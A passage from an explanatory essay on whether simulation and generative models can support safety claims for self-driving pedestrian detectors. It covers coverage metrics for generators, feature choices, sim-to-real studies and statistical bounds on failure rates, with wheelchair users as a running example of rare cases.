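precision = (1/M) × number of yⱼ with ‖yⱼ − xᵢ‖ ≤ rₖ(xᵢ) for some i.

They use k = 3 and 50,000 images of each kind.

Suppose a maker has 10,000 street images, ten of which show wheelchair users. The generator reproduces the other 9,990 perfectly but never generates a wheelchair. Its recall is 99.9%. Real generators score well below 100%, so the maker would have no reason to notice ten more missing images.

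Recall has other faults. An unusual generated image has no close neighbours, so its sphere is very wide and many real images can fall inside it. When Naeem and colleagues added a generator's most distorted images to the comparison, recall rose by more than 11% for faces and 15% for bedrooms. In another test, recall was only 0.67 for two sets of random points from the same distribution. When they imitated a generator that increasingly favours the digit 0 over the other nine, recall did not reflect the loss of variety until more than 90% of the digits were zeros.

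They propose to draw the spheres only around real images, which contain fewer oddities. *Coverage*, their replacement for recall, is the share of real images with at least one generated image nearby:

coverage = (1/N) × number of xᵢ with ‖yⱼ − xᵢ‖ ≤ rₖ(xᵢ) for some j.

*Density*, their replacement for precision, counts how many real images' spheres each generated image falls into:

density = (1/kM) × number of pairs (i, j) with ‖yⱼ − xᵢ‖ ≤ rₖ(xᵢ).

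Coverage fell steadily in the test with the zeros, and adding distorted pictures changed it by less than 2%. Naeem and colleagues also calculated that a perfect generator has an expected coverage of 1 − 1/2ᵏ when the numbers of real and generated images are large and equal. They recommend k = 5 and 10,000 images of each kind, which gives 96.9%.

Even a perfect generator leaves about 310 of 10,000 real images uncovered by chance. If the real images were independent, the coverage score would vary by about 0.17 percentage points from one sample to the next. Leaving out every wheelchair user lowers the score by at most 0.1 points, a drop the maker could not distinguish from chance.

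Even rarer cases can count as covered when the model never generates them. Suppose only three of the 10,000 real images show people in mascot costumes. Each of these images can have at most two other mascots among its five nearest neighbours, so its sphere must extend to images of ordinary pedestrians. A generated image of an ordinary pedestrian may then fall inside the sphere, and the mascot would count as covered. The same can happen to any kind of pedestrian with five or fewer images.

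Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, put six pairs of such scores through 14 kinds of simple test, using artificial data with known right answers. In one test, the real data had ten clusters, and they gradually removed nine from the synthetic data. In another, the real and synthetic data overlapped by a fifth, so both scores should have been close to 0.2. Every score failed many of the tests, and Räisä and colleagues conclude that all current measures of this kind are flawed. Some of their criteria are strict, requiring scores close to 0 or 1 in extreme cases, and a score that fails them could still rank two generators correctly. But a maker needs to know whether a particular generator is good enough, and can't tell that from a ranking.

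Other researchers are trying to fix the formulas. *Unifying and extending Precision Recall metrics for assessing generative models* (Sykes, Simon and Rabin, 2024) shows that most of these scores are the end points of a curve relating precision to recall, and recovers the whole curve. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) proposes more robust versions of density and coverage. A better formula would still depend on the features used to compute it.

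### Which differences count

All these scores treat two images as similar if their features are close together. Comparing pixels directly doesn't work well, because moving a picture sideways by one pixel changes many of the values. Researchers therefore usually take features from a network that others have trained to classify photographs, most often on a collection called ImageNet.

The choice of feature network can change the result greatly. Naeem and colleagues tested generated recordings of people saying the digits from zero to nine, represented as pictures of the sound. Coverage was 0.020 with features from an ImageNet network and 0.653 with features from an untrained network with random weights. The second figure is more sensible, since the recordings did include a good range of digits. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023), Stein, Cresswell and colleagues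 compared 17 measures and nine feature networks. They found that common measures such as FID did not reflect how realistic people judged the pictures from diffusion models, a newer type of generator. They recommend using features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels.

Street scenes are closer to ImageNet than pictures of sound are, but only three of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are of people: scuba divers, bridegrooms and baseball players. Almost a hundred are breeds of dog, as Kynkäänniemi and colleagues mention. A network trained on these categories has to tell one terrier from another, but it can do well without distinguishing a wheelchair user from someone sitting on a bench. If the features of those two images are close together, a generator that draws people on benches will appear to cover wheelchair users.

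The maker could train a feature network on pictures of different kinds of pedestrians, but it would first have to decide which kinds to distinguish and have someone label the pictures. The measurement would then depend on those labels for the concept that nobody could define over pixels.

### The missing centre line

Katz and colleagues compare pixels directly in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, which is more reasonable for tiny pictures that all show the same runway. For each training picture oᵢ, taken with the aircraft in state sᵢ, they find the latent variables z that bring the generator closest to it:

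dᵢ = min over z of ‖oᵢ − g(sᵢ, z)‖.

Their recall is the share of training pictures with dᵢ no greater than a threshold r_max. They use verification software to find the minimum over the whole range of z. This is an advantage over the other measures because the result doesn't depend on which pictures a random sample includes.

The team had also trained a second small network as a candidate for the proof. It learned as a GAN does, rather than by copying the larger generator, and it suffered mode collapse. It seemed to draw the runway only as it looks between two dashes of the centre line, so the dashes were missing.

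The measure clearly showed the collapse. The distances were larger for the collapsed generator, and in its worst match, the closest picture it could draw lacked large parts of a dash. For the generator used in the proof, the worst match had only a slight error in the angle of the line at the runway's edge. Katz and colleagues had also spotted the collapse by looking at a few pictures, but the measure checks all 10,000. The collapse mattered for the proof because a theorem about the collapsed generator would have covered a runway on which the camera never sees a dash.

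They plot recall for a range of r_max values instead of choosing one, which is enough to show that one generator is better than the other. To claim that a generator covers the training images, though, someone has to decide how close a generated image must be to a real one to count as a match. Changing one pixel from white to black gives a distance of 1. In the coarse images of the braking studies, where a distant pedestrian would fill only part of one pixel, a generated image could be within 1 of a real one and still lack the pedestrian.

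The choice of distance measure also matters. On the grey images of the braking problem, Akinwande and colleagues report that their model's average pixel error was about 10% lower than the older GAN's, which makes the two seem similar. On a measure of structural similarity, their model scored 0.713 and the GAN 0.449. They explain that the GAN reproduces the overall brightness but loses the structure of the scene.

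Even perfect recall would only mean that the generator matches its own training pictures, with whatever the flight simulator left out of them.

### Counting different pictures

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, estimate how many different pictures a generator can produce. Their test uses the birthday paradox, the surprising fact that among only 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday. If a generator produces N different pictures equally often, the chance of finding a duplicate among M of them is about

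1 − exp(−M²/2N).

Arora and Zhang generate a batch of M pictures, use software to pick out the 20 most similar pairs, and check those pairs for duplicates by eye. If a generator can produce N different pictures, duplicates become likely once M is close to the square root of N. So if batches of M pictures often contain a duplicate, they estimate that the generator can produce about M² different pictures.

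Samples of about 400 faces from one well-known GAN, trained on photographs of celebrities, contained a duplicate at least half the time. This suggests that it could produce no more than about 160,000 different faces, fewer than the 200,000 photographs in its training data. Another design needed samples of about 1,000 faces, which suggests a limit of about a million. The results also varied by subject for a generator of small pictures, which produced a duplicate within 500 aeroplanes but within only 50 cars, so it could produce perhaps 2,500 different cars.

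The test can mislead if a generator produces a few pictures very often and a huge number of others rarely, because the frequent ones cause duplicates. Arora and Zhang reply that such a generator would be faulty anyway. More importantly for a car maker, counting pictures is no check on what they show, so a generator could draw a million different pedestrians without including any in a wheelchair.

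A person also has to decide what counts as a duplicate. Suppose two generated pedestrians look the same except that one carries a white cane. Someone checking for variety might reasonably call them duplicates, but a driver would know from the cane that the pedestrian may not see the car coming.

### Objects that a generator never draws

In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) try to identify what a model leaves out rather than how much. They run a segmentation network, which labels each pixel with one of 336 kinds of object, on 10,000 generated images and 10,000 training images. They then compare the area that each kind of object takes up in the two sets.

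Bau and colleagues found that a generator trained on photographs of churches produced pictures with too few people, cars and fences. They also compared three bedroom generators with the training photographs, using a score like FID but calculated from the areas of the objects. A lower score means a closer match. The generators scored 428.4, 85.2 and 22.6, while two samples of real bedrooms scored 5.57 against each other. Even the best generator's pictures contained too few people, doors and wardrobes.

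Rarity can't fully explain these gaps. People were more common than fountains in the church photographs, but the generator neglected people. Bau and colleagues suggest that a generator may skip objects that are hard to draw and still produce pictures of high average quality.

They then took real photographs that contained the missing objects and looked for the closest picture the generator could make. Searching the latent variables of a 15-layer generator often fails, so a mismatch could be the fault of the search rather than the generator. They therefore ignored the first few layers and searched for the best input to the later ones. The later layers can produce every picture the whole generator can, so if they can't reproduce a photograph, the whole generator can't either. When they tried the search on pictures the generator had made, it recovered them almost perfectly, so a large mismatch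 on a real photograph is good evidence of an omission.

The generator left out large human figures rather than drawing them badly, and filled the space with background, so nothing in the picture looked wrong. Someone checking the output for faults could look at thousands of such pictures without realising that people were missing.

The comparison of areas depends on a list of categories. If the list contains "person" but not "wheelchair user", a generator that draws everyone on foot can match the real images closely. The segmentation network also has to recognise the objects. If it doesn't recognise a person in a cardboard robot suit in the real images, the comparison won't show that the generated images leave such people out.

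An engineer can search for the closest picture without a list, using only a photograph. For example, she could photograph a wheelchair user and check whether the wheelchair disappears from the reconstruction. If the wheelchair remained, that would prove less than if it disappeared, because the later layers alone can draw things that the whole generator can't. She would also have to think of photographing a wheelchair user.

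### Driving videos

Generators of driving videos are far more capable than these early GANs, but much of the published evidence about rare cases consists of examples that the developers chose. *Xiaomi Auto World Model* has pictures of tigers and horses on the road, and *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) shows a horse in a city and a snowy road at night. These examples show that the models can generate those scenes, but not whether they can generate others. The benchmark *WorldLens* (2025) includes 26,808 human ratings of generated videos, but these ratings don't cover the cases that a model never generates.

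In *DriveOddsBench*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare models with what happened on real roads. They gave 11 video models the first two seconds of each of 200 real recordings, or as much of that as each model accepts. Each model then generated 16 continuations of each recording, making 35,200 videos. Software measured quantities such as the distance to the vehicle ahead in both the generated and the real continuations.

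If a model generates each continuation as often as it would occur in reality, the real continuation should look like one more sample alongside the model's 16. Its measured distance is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 17, so it should be the smallest or the largest in 2/17 of cases, or 11.8%. This holds even though each real situation happened only once and nobody knows its true probabilities.

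The real outcome fell outside the range of all 16 samples in 28% of cases for the best model and 61% for the worst. In an example Liu and colleagues chose to illustrate the problem, the vehicle ahead braked in reality but not in any of the 16 videos. Testing a braking system with those videos would not have shown how it responds to that vehicle braking.

This is the most careful of the measurements on driving videos. Liu and colleagues fixed their main analyses before measuring any test recordings, and they checked their software against lidar. Their measure also depends much less on an undefined concept, because a distance in metres means the same thing in every scene. But it covers other vehicles and the car's own motion, not pedestrians. An outcome outside 16 samples might also have appeared in the next one, so the test doesn't show that the model can never produce it. And with only 200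 recordings, a situation that occurs once in 1,000 recordings would be absent from the test about 82% of the time.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

Everything so far compares a generator with a collection of real images, so it can't reveal what the collection lacks. Statisticians do have a way to estimate how much a sample has missed. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed it while working on the Enigma cipher during the Second World War, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts. If n is the size of the sample and Φ₁ is the number of categories that appear in it exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate is

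probability that the next observation belongs to an unseen category ≈ Φ₁/n.

Suppose a maker records 10,000 pedestrians at random and sorts them into kinds. Twelve kinds appear only once, such as a person on stilts and a person on a handcycle. The estimate is then that 12/10,000, or about 0.12%, of the pedestrians the car meets will be of a kind missing from the recordings. The reasoning is that if many kinds appeared only once, the recordings probably narrowly missed others.

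This estimate lets the maker learn something about the missing kinds without knowing what they are, but it isn't very precise. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the average squared error in the worst case between 0.6080/n and 0.6179/n. For 10,000 pedestrians, that is a typical error of about 0.8 percentage points, far more than the estimate itself. The error is usually much smaller when few kinds appear only once.

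The pedestrians also have to be a random sample of those the car will meet, and recordings from one town don't provide that. And the maker has to count people instead of frames. A person on stilts who is in view for five seconds at 20 frames a second appears in 100 frames. Counting frames would make this kind of pedestrian seem common, and the estimate would be too low.

The more basic difficulty is that the estimate depends on what the maker counts as a "kind". If the maker sorts the same 10,000 people only into those on foot and those using wheels, both groups appear many times, so the estimate is zero. If the maker sorts them by exact outfit, perhaps 9,700 outfits appear only once, and the estimate is 97%. Both calculations are correct and use the same recordings. The estimate is useful only if the categories match the differences that could make the detector fail, and nobody knows all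 of those.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to machine-learning systems. It estimates how much of a system's use will fall into states with too few examples or none. This is closer to what a maker needs, since one picture of a handcycle is hardly enough to train or test a detector, but the maker still has to define the states.

### One kind at a time

A maker can learn much more from these measures by applying them to one kind of pedestrian at a time. For example, it could collect 1,000 real images of wheelchair users and calculate recall on those alone. With suitable features, a generator that never draws wheelchairs could score close to zero on them, even if it scores 99.9% on all street images together. Engineers could also look at the closest generated picture for each real one, to see whether it shows a wheelchair user or just someone sitting down. They could do the same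 for people in costumes or on crutches.

Used this way, the measures can detect when a model leaves out any kind of pedestrian that someone has thought of and photographed. They don't supply the missing definition of a pedestrian, because people make part of that judgement when they choose the features, the distance threshold or the list of categories. The Good–Turing estimate can indicate how much lies outside a list, but not whether the missing 0.12% are people on stilts, people on handcycles or somebody the detector will fail to recognise.

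## Do results in simulation hold in the world?

A maker also needs to know whether a detector that passes a test in simulation would pass the same test on a street. Engineers can find out by running the test in both places and comparing the results, but much of the research has focused on making simulations more realistic.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 peer-reviewed studies of the *reality gap*, the difference between what engineers observe or conclude in simulation and in the world. Of these, 76% try to reduce the gap, mostly through more realistic scenarios, road users and sensor data. Nearly all (94%) report some kind of measurement or validation, but only 61 studies measure more than one of four things: the sensor data, the driving behaviour, the vehicle's motion and the safety outcome. A study that measures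 only how realistic its images are can't show whether the extra realism changes any test result.

Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish two ways a simulator can mislead engineers. If it is easier than reality, it can create *false confidence* by hiding failures that would happen on the road. It can also show failures that would not happen there, and engineers then spend time responding to these *false alarms* by repairing a system that works. For the braking system, false confidence is more dangerous because the car may hit someone.

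Greater resemblance doesn't by itself rule out either error. The review shows a camera recording next to a comparable simulation, which differs in its general look, vehicle model, road markings and rendering of road users. Nobody can tell from the two pictures which of these differences would change a verdict, since a detector might ignore the odd road markings but depend heavily on the texture of a coat.

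### A dummy on a test track

The hesitating pedestrian described earlier in a few lines of simulator code has also been tested on a real track, using a dummy. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) built a detailed digital copy of a track in California and simulated a car turning right as the pedestrian crossed. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far it walked before hesitating and how long it hesitated. They counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other, which happened in 2% of 1,294 simulated runs.

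They chose seven of these cases for the track and ran each several times, with a real car and a dummy on a motorised platform:

| Verdict in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Narrowly safe | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The track tests reproduced 62.5% of the simulation's unsafe verdicts and 93.3% of its safe ones. The car hit the dummy in one of the five unsafe track runs.

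This result supports using simulation to find failures. Eight people needed half a day to set up the track and another half a day to do about 25 runs. If 2% of randomly chosen cases were also unsafe on the track, the team would have needed about 50 runs to find each unsafe one, but they needed fewer than two with cases chosen in simulation.

The 93.3% is less reassuring, because simulation passed nearly all the cases. If one in 15 safe verdicts were wrong across all 1,294 cases, about 85 of the cases that passed would be unsafe on the track, compared with about 16 of those that failed. The real number is probably much lower than 85, since ten of the 15 runs used cases the team chose because they were close to failure. But the other five runs, which used clearly safe cases, are too few to show how much lower.

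Simulation and track tests can also agree that a case is safe but differ on how close the car comes to the pedestrian. In one narrowly safe case, the smallest distance was 4.78 metres in simulation but ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres across five track runs. All five runs were safe, but a maker could not have relied on the simulated margin. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) argues more generally that a capability can transfer to the real world without its safety margin.

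Fremont and colleagues also measured the largest difference between the car's simulated and real paths. With a firm limit on this difference, engineers could transfer a guarantee from the simulation to the real car by subtracting the limit from the simulated distance. But the measured differences were between about 5 and 11, on a scale that combines metres and seconds, and the simulated distances in the seven chosen cases were all below 6 metres. The team concluded that their simulator was not yet accurate enough to give guarantees about the real car.

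The tests provide little evidence about how pedestrians look, because the three varied quantities all concern movement and the track runs used a dummy throughout. In four of the six unsafe runs, the probable cause was poor planning, such as switching between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking it. Only the collision seems to have resulted from a perception failure, in which the software did not detect the dummy for at least a second.

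### One small car, four kinds of test

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a small robot car to find out which parts of a simulation cause wrong verdicts. They ran the same courses in four ways:

- In simulation, software provides both the car's motion and its sensor data.
- With the *vehicle in the loop*, a real car drives around the room, but its driving software receives simulated sensor data.
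- In *mixed reality*, the real car uses its own sensors, and software adds virtual obstacles to their data.
- In the real test, the car, the sensors and the obstacles are all physical.

They tested two driving systems. One is a neural network that steers directly from camera images and was trained on 50 laps the team recorded in the first room. The other finds obstacles by grouping lidar points and then plans a path around them. The easy course has obstacles on straight sections, and the harder one has an obstacle on a bend and another just after it. A third course is in a different room.

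The table gives the number of runs in which the car left the track or hit an obstacle:

| System and course | Simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality | Real test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, harder | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, new room | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
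| Lidar, harder | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Lidar, new room | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Simulation matched the real failure count in three of the six rows, and all three had no failures. In the other three, it produced one false alarm and two cases of false confidence. These are small numbers from a toy-sized car, and Lambertenghi and colleagues accept that their simulator's plain graphics may have exaggerated the gap. They still expect similar problems, of a different size, with industrial simulators and full-size vehicles.

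When the researchers sent identical commands to a real car and a simulated one, the simulation overestimated the distance travelled by about 30%. Using the real car with simulated sensor data nearly eliminated this error. But the more accurate motion did not correct the result on the harder course, where the camera system still failed all five runs with simulated data, though it completed every run in reality.

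Mixed reality matched the real failure count in every row. Its camera images were much closer to the real ones than simulation's were, with a structural similarity of 0.93 against 0.21 when obstacles were in view. This resemblance probably helped, but the evidence for that comes from comparing the verdicts.

In another test, the researchers gave the lidar system the true positions of the obstacles on the harder course, so it no longer had to detect them. It then completed all eight runs both in simulation and in reality. Its failures had therefore come from perception, and the simulator's idealised sensor data had hidden them.

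Mixed reality would help less with the perception specification gap. It uses real roads, light and sensor noise, but software still draws the virtual pedestrians. If the software draws every wheelchair user badly, putting those drawings into a real street scene does not correct them.

### When a neural network generates the test

Learned video simulators make it harder to tell what caused a failure. In *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, the driving software chooses an action, a separate program updates the state of the simulated world, and a video generator produces the next camera images. If the car hits a pedestrian, the driving software may have braked too late, or the generator may have shown the pedestrian in the wrong place.

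Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, argue that engineers should validate such a generator before accepting any test results from it. They compared two driving models, Vista and Epona, and the one that scored better for visual quality was worse at following the car's actions. Following those actions matters more than visual quality in a braking test, because the test doesn't work if the street keeps approaching at the same speed after the car brakes.

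They trace part of the problem to the training recordings, which mostly show what human drivers chose to do. Few drivers keep accelerating towards someone on a crossing, so a generator has few examples of what happens next. A faulty braking system might do that, and the generator would then have to extrapolate in the case that matters most.

Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence, from L0 to L4:

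- **L0:** The videos look realistic and stay stable over time.
- **L1:** Different actions lead to correspondingly different videos.
- **L2:** The developer states the conditions and length of video for which the reactions are valid, and the simulator refuses to judge anything else.
- **L3:** Engineers can tell whether the simulator or the driving software caused a failure.
- **L4:** Measurements show that good results in the simulator go with good results in reality, within the stated conditions.

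A simulator's verdicts would count as evidence of safety only if it reached L4. The paper has so far applied only L0, L1 and part of L2 to the two models, and it acknowledges that real failure data for L3 are scarce. It also describes the gap between a generated world and the real one as immeasurable, since no recording exists of an invented future. That seems too strong, because engineers can stage the same situation on a track many times and compare how often the car fails there and in simulation. L4 depends on comparisons like this.

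A neural reconstruction of a recorded drive is easier to check, because engineers can compare its images with the recording. However, they can check only appearance this way. Once the simulated car brakes earlier than the recorded one did, the recording no longer shows what should happen next.

### Simulators that are too kind

Much recent work comparing learned simulators with reference outcomes concerns robots that handle objects, where failing a test usually means dropping an object. The results may not carry over to cars, but they show how learned simulators can get failures wrong.

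*StressDream* (2026) reports that ordinary generated videos often miss failures that could follow from the same starting images and actions. It steers the generator towards a failure described in text while keeping the video plausible, and applies this method to a driving model as well as to robots. The method could help a tester check whether a braking system copes with a pedestrian who suddenly turns back, but the tester must first think of that case and describe it.

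Adding failures to the training data helps only partly. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) trained a model on simulated robot runs, some of them deliberately disturbed. This made the model better at telling successes from failures, but it also wrongly predicted failure for 38% of successful runs, up from 31%. On a group of tasks for which it had seen no disturbed runs, the model scored 0.493 at distinguishing failures from successes, where random guessing would score 0.5.

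Learned simulators also create false alarms. In *RoboWorld* (2026), objects sometimes fall apart or change shape after a simulated robot touches them. These faults are fairly easy to notice, and a second model that scores the videos has a special mark for them. It would be harder to notice if a pedestrian walked behind a van and never reappeared.

Even an apparent match can be misleading. *WorldFailBench* (2026) checks whether generated runs fail in the same way and at the same stage as reference runs. In one example, the reference robot fails while placing the third bowl on a stack, but the simulated robot fails while picking up the first. A pass/fail comparison would count this as agreement, and an engineer who relied on it would try to fix the wrong part of the robot.

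Akinwande and colleagues, whose world model of the braking problem has the sun's altitude as an input, write that failures found in world models have been shown to transfer to real systems. They cite Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), but the experiments in that paper, *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, support a related but different claim, that a world model can detect a robot's failures. Ward and colleagues train a model on normal robot behaviour and raise an alarm when its uncertainty about what will happen next is unusually high. Their data include real failures by two-armed robots handling cables in a data centre, and the method's detection rate was 3.8% higher than that of the next-best learned method.

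This is evidence that a learned model can help detect real failures as they happen. To show that simulated failures transfer, researchers would have to find failures in the model and then try to reproduce them on the robot, as Fremont and colleagues did with the dummy. Ward and colleagues warn that the limit on false alarms may no longer hold if the surroundings change or the hardware wears out.

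### Ranking systems and predicting failure rates

Developers often use simulation to decide which of several systems is best, and a simulator can do this well even if its failure rates are wrong. Suppose three detectors miss 10, 20 and 40 pedestrians in every 10,000 on real streets, but only 1, 2 and 4 in simulation. The simulator ranks them correctly but understates each miss rate by a factor of ten.

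Two common measures of agreement would not reveal this error. The Pearson correlation is 1 when two sets of numbers lie exactly on a rising straight line, as these do. The *mean maximum rank violation*, which penalises a simulator for putting two systems in the wrong order, would be zero here. According to *Physical AI* (2026), researchers use both to compare success rates in simulation with those of real robots.

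WorldGym, which uses a learned video model in place of a hand-built simulator, does fairly well on correlation. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) explains that it starts from real images, generates many possible continuations and has a vision-language model score them. *Physical AI* gives a correlation of 0.78 between WorldGym's success rates and real ones for robots working at a table, so a straight-line prediction from WorldGym would account for about 61% of the variation in real success rates. WorldGym is useful for choosing which robot software to try first, but much too imprecise for estimating how often a car will hit someone.

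*Sim2Real-AD* (2026) reports a similar pattern for driving. It compares several driving systems in the CARLA simulator after changing their inputs to resemble those of a real car. The best system completed only 8 of 30 simulated drives, but the paper reports that tests on a full-size vehicle confirmed the systems' ranking in simulation.

Rankings don't always transfer either. On the harder course in the small-car experiment, the lidar system did much better than the camera system in simulation, with 0 failures in 8 runs against 5 in 5. In the real tests it did worse, with 4 failures in 8 runs against none in 5. A developer choosing between them in simulation would have picked the worse one for that course. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a CARLA benchmark for comparing driving systems in unfamiliar situations, sensibly doesn't claim that its results transfer directly to the road.

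To estimate a real failure rate, engineers can correct the simulator with a small number of paired tests. *Physical AI* describes a method of this kind, which in its simplest form is

estimated real rate = average simulated result + average of (real result − simulated result) over the pairs.

Suppose the detector finds 99% of 10,000 simulated pedestrians. In 200 paired tests, it finds 198 pedestrians in simulation and 192 in reality. The average difference is −3 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 96%.

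This works even if the simulator is inaccurate, but the simulated tests save much effort only if the simulator predicts most of the detector's real misses. With the 200 real tests alone, the 96% would have a margin of error of about 2.7 points. Adding the 10,000 simulated tests reduces it only to about 2.4, even if both of the pedestrians missed in simulation were also missed in reality. Rare failures are also a problem, because if the detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000, there is a 98% chance that 200 paired tests will include no misses to learn from.

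### Finding a failure and showing that there are none

A simulated failure suggests that the car would fail in a particular real situation. Engineers can set up that situation on a track. If the car fails there, the track test is enough to show that the system has a fault, and they don't need to trust the simulator.

A failure found in simulation may be real even if it doesn't recur in the first real-world test. Fremont and colleagues ran one of their unsafe cases four times, and the car was unsafe in only two of the runs. A team that had run it once could have dismissed a real problem as a false alarm. Even with four runs, a car that fails half the time in some situation will be safe in all of them about 6% of the time.

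A clean record in simulation is much harder to confirm with real tests. It suggests that the car would not fail in any of the situations the simulator represents, but one successful real test covers only one of them. Running more simulations doesn't help if the simulator can't produce the failure. The small car's simulated lidar gave idealised readings, so another thousand runs of the harder course might well have shown no failures either.

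Real-world tests can put an upper bound on the failure rate, but a low bound requires many tests. If a system passes n randomly chosen, independent tests without failing, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show with the same confidence that a detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000, they would need to test it on about 30,000 pedestrians without a miss. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving to show that a car causes no more deaths than human drivers.

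In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), an indoor robot with a formally verified safety layer completed 18 real runs without a collision. It collided in 27.8% of runs without the layer. This is fairly good evidence that the layer helps, but 18 runs are too few to show that collisions are rare. If the true collision rate were as high as 15%, the robot would still have about a 5% chance of completing all 18 without one. The formal proof adds support beyond these runs, provided that the robot's sensors work as the proof assumes.

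### Pedestrians nobody has tested

Suppose a maker runs 300 paired tests with randomly chosen pedestrians, and the simulator gives the right verdict every time. By the 3/n rule, the simulator is probably wrong for fewer than 1% of such pedestrians. But if one pedestrian in 500 uses a wheelchair, there is about a 55% chance that none of the 300 tests included a wheelchair user.

The small-car experiment shows that a simulator can match reality on one set of tests and fail to match it on another. On the easy course, simulation and reality agreed perfectly for both driving systems. For the harder course, the researchers kept the same track, room and car and moved only the obstacles, but the simulation gave the wrong result for both systems.

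The third course is closer to the problem of an unfamiliar pedestrian. The camera system was trained on images of the first room, and in the new room it failed every real run but passed every simulated one. Lambertenghi and colleagues think the simulator's unchanging visuals probably hid how unfamiliar the real room looked. A simulator could hide the strangeness of a cardboard robot suit in the same way, by drawing its wearer too much like the pedestrians the detector was trained on.

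Testers can look for such weaknesses by changing whatever the developers kept fixed. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) does this for a system that learned to turn a reversing car around at speed. The developers had reported 90.11% success, but the system completed the manoeuvre in only 18.7% of 1,152 independent trials. Most failures occurred in conditions that training had never varied, including the weather and whether the car was steady at the start. Testers of a pedestrian detector could similarly list what all the recorded pedestrians have in common, such as being on foot, and then change it.

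Braking results carry over to new kinds of pedestrian because the brakes work the same way whoever is in the road. If paired tests with adults on foot show that the simulated stopping distance is right, engineers can use it for wheelchair users too. Detection results don't carry over, so each kind of pedestrian needs its own paired tests, and engineers can't run those for a kind nobody has thought of.

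## How much real-world assurance remains after a proof in simulation

Suppose a maker has proved that its detector finds every pedestrian the input model can produce, with slack ε around each image. For pedestrians picked at random from the streets where the car will drive, the detector can then fail only in scenes that the model doesn't cover or labels wrongly, so

real miss rate ≤ share of real pedestrians that the model fails to cover or mislabels.

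Let u be the share on the right. If u is 0.5% and the detector finds nine in ten of those pedestrians, its real miss rate is 0.05%. But the proof doesn't cover those pedestrians, so the lowest upper limit on the miss rate it supports is u.

### Checking coverage on 10,000 street images

To estimate u, engineers could photograph n different pedestrians chosen at random, search the model for a close match to each image, and have a person check the labels. The chance that the model passes on all n is (1 − u)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when

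(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives u ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If the model succeeds on all n images, engineers can be 95% confident that u is below about 3/n, because any larger u would produce a perfect result less than 5% of the time. For n = 10,000, that limit is 0.0003, or three pedestrians in 10,000. If the model fails on one of the images, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

This limit is an average over all pedestrians. If one in 500 uses a wheelchair, the sample will contain about 20 wheelchair users. If the model matches all 20, we can conclude with the same confidence only that it covers at least 86% of wheelchair users.

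Li and colleagues use a different formula to measure how well their perception contracts hold. If a share p̂ of n random readings falls inside the contract, the true share is at least

p̂ − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

with confidence 1 − δ. For 10,000 readings that all fall inside, this guarantees 98.8% at 95% confidence, while the 3/n rule guarantees 99.97%. But their formula also works when some readings fall outside, as many did in the landing study.

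### The same images without the proof

The maker could skip the model and run the detector on the same 10,000 images. If it finds every pedestrian, the same calculation gives the same limit, 0.0003. This is much less work, because nobody has to build a simulator, prove anything or search for matches.

Direct testing can even give a tighter upper limit on the miss rate, since a detector may succeed on images that the model doesn't cover. Suppose the model has no match for 50 of the 10,000 images, but the detector finds the pedestrian in all 10,000. The coverage check then gives a limit of about 0.63%, and the direct test gives a limit of 0.03%.

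If engineers establish coverage by sampling, the proof adds nothing to what they could learn about one detector's average miss rate by testing it on the same sample. The proof can support a tighter upper limit on that rate if they have another reason to believe in coverage, as they do for stop signs made to a fixed design. It can also help with questions other than the average miss rate.

### What the proof can still add

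The share u depends on the model and the tolerance, so the same limit applies to every detector that passes the same proof. A maker with 20 finished detectors gains only a little from this, because it can instead run them all on the stored images. To limit all 20 miss rates at once, it divides the 5% risk of error among them, which raises the limit for each from 3/n to 6/n.

A proof's advantage over testing is larger if engineers learn from the test images. If they retrain a detector until it finds every pedestrian it had missed, its perfect score on those images no longer shows how it will do on others. With a proof, they can study the images as much as they like, provided they don't adjust the generative model to fit them or prove the claim for a smaller tolerance.

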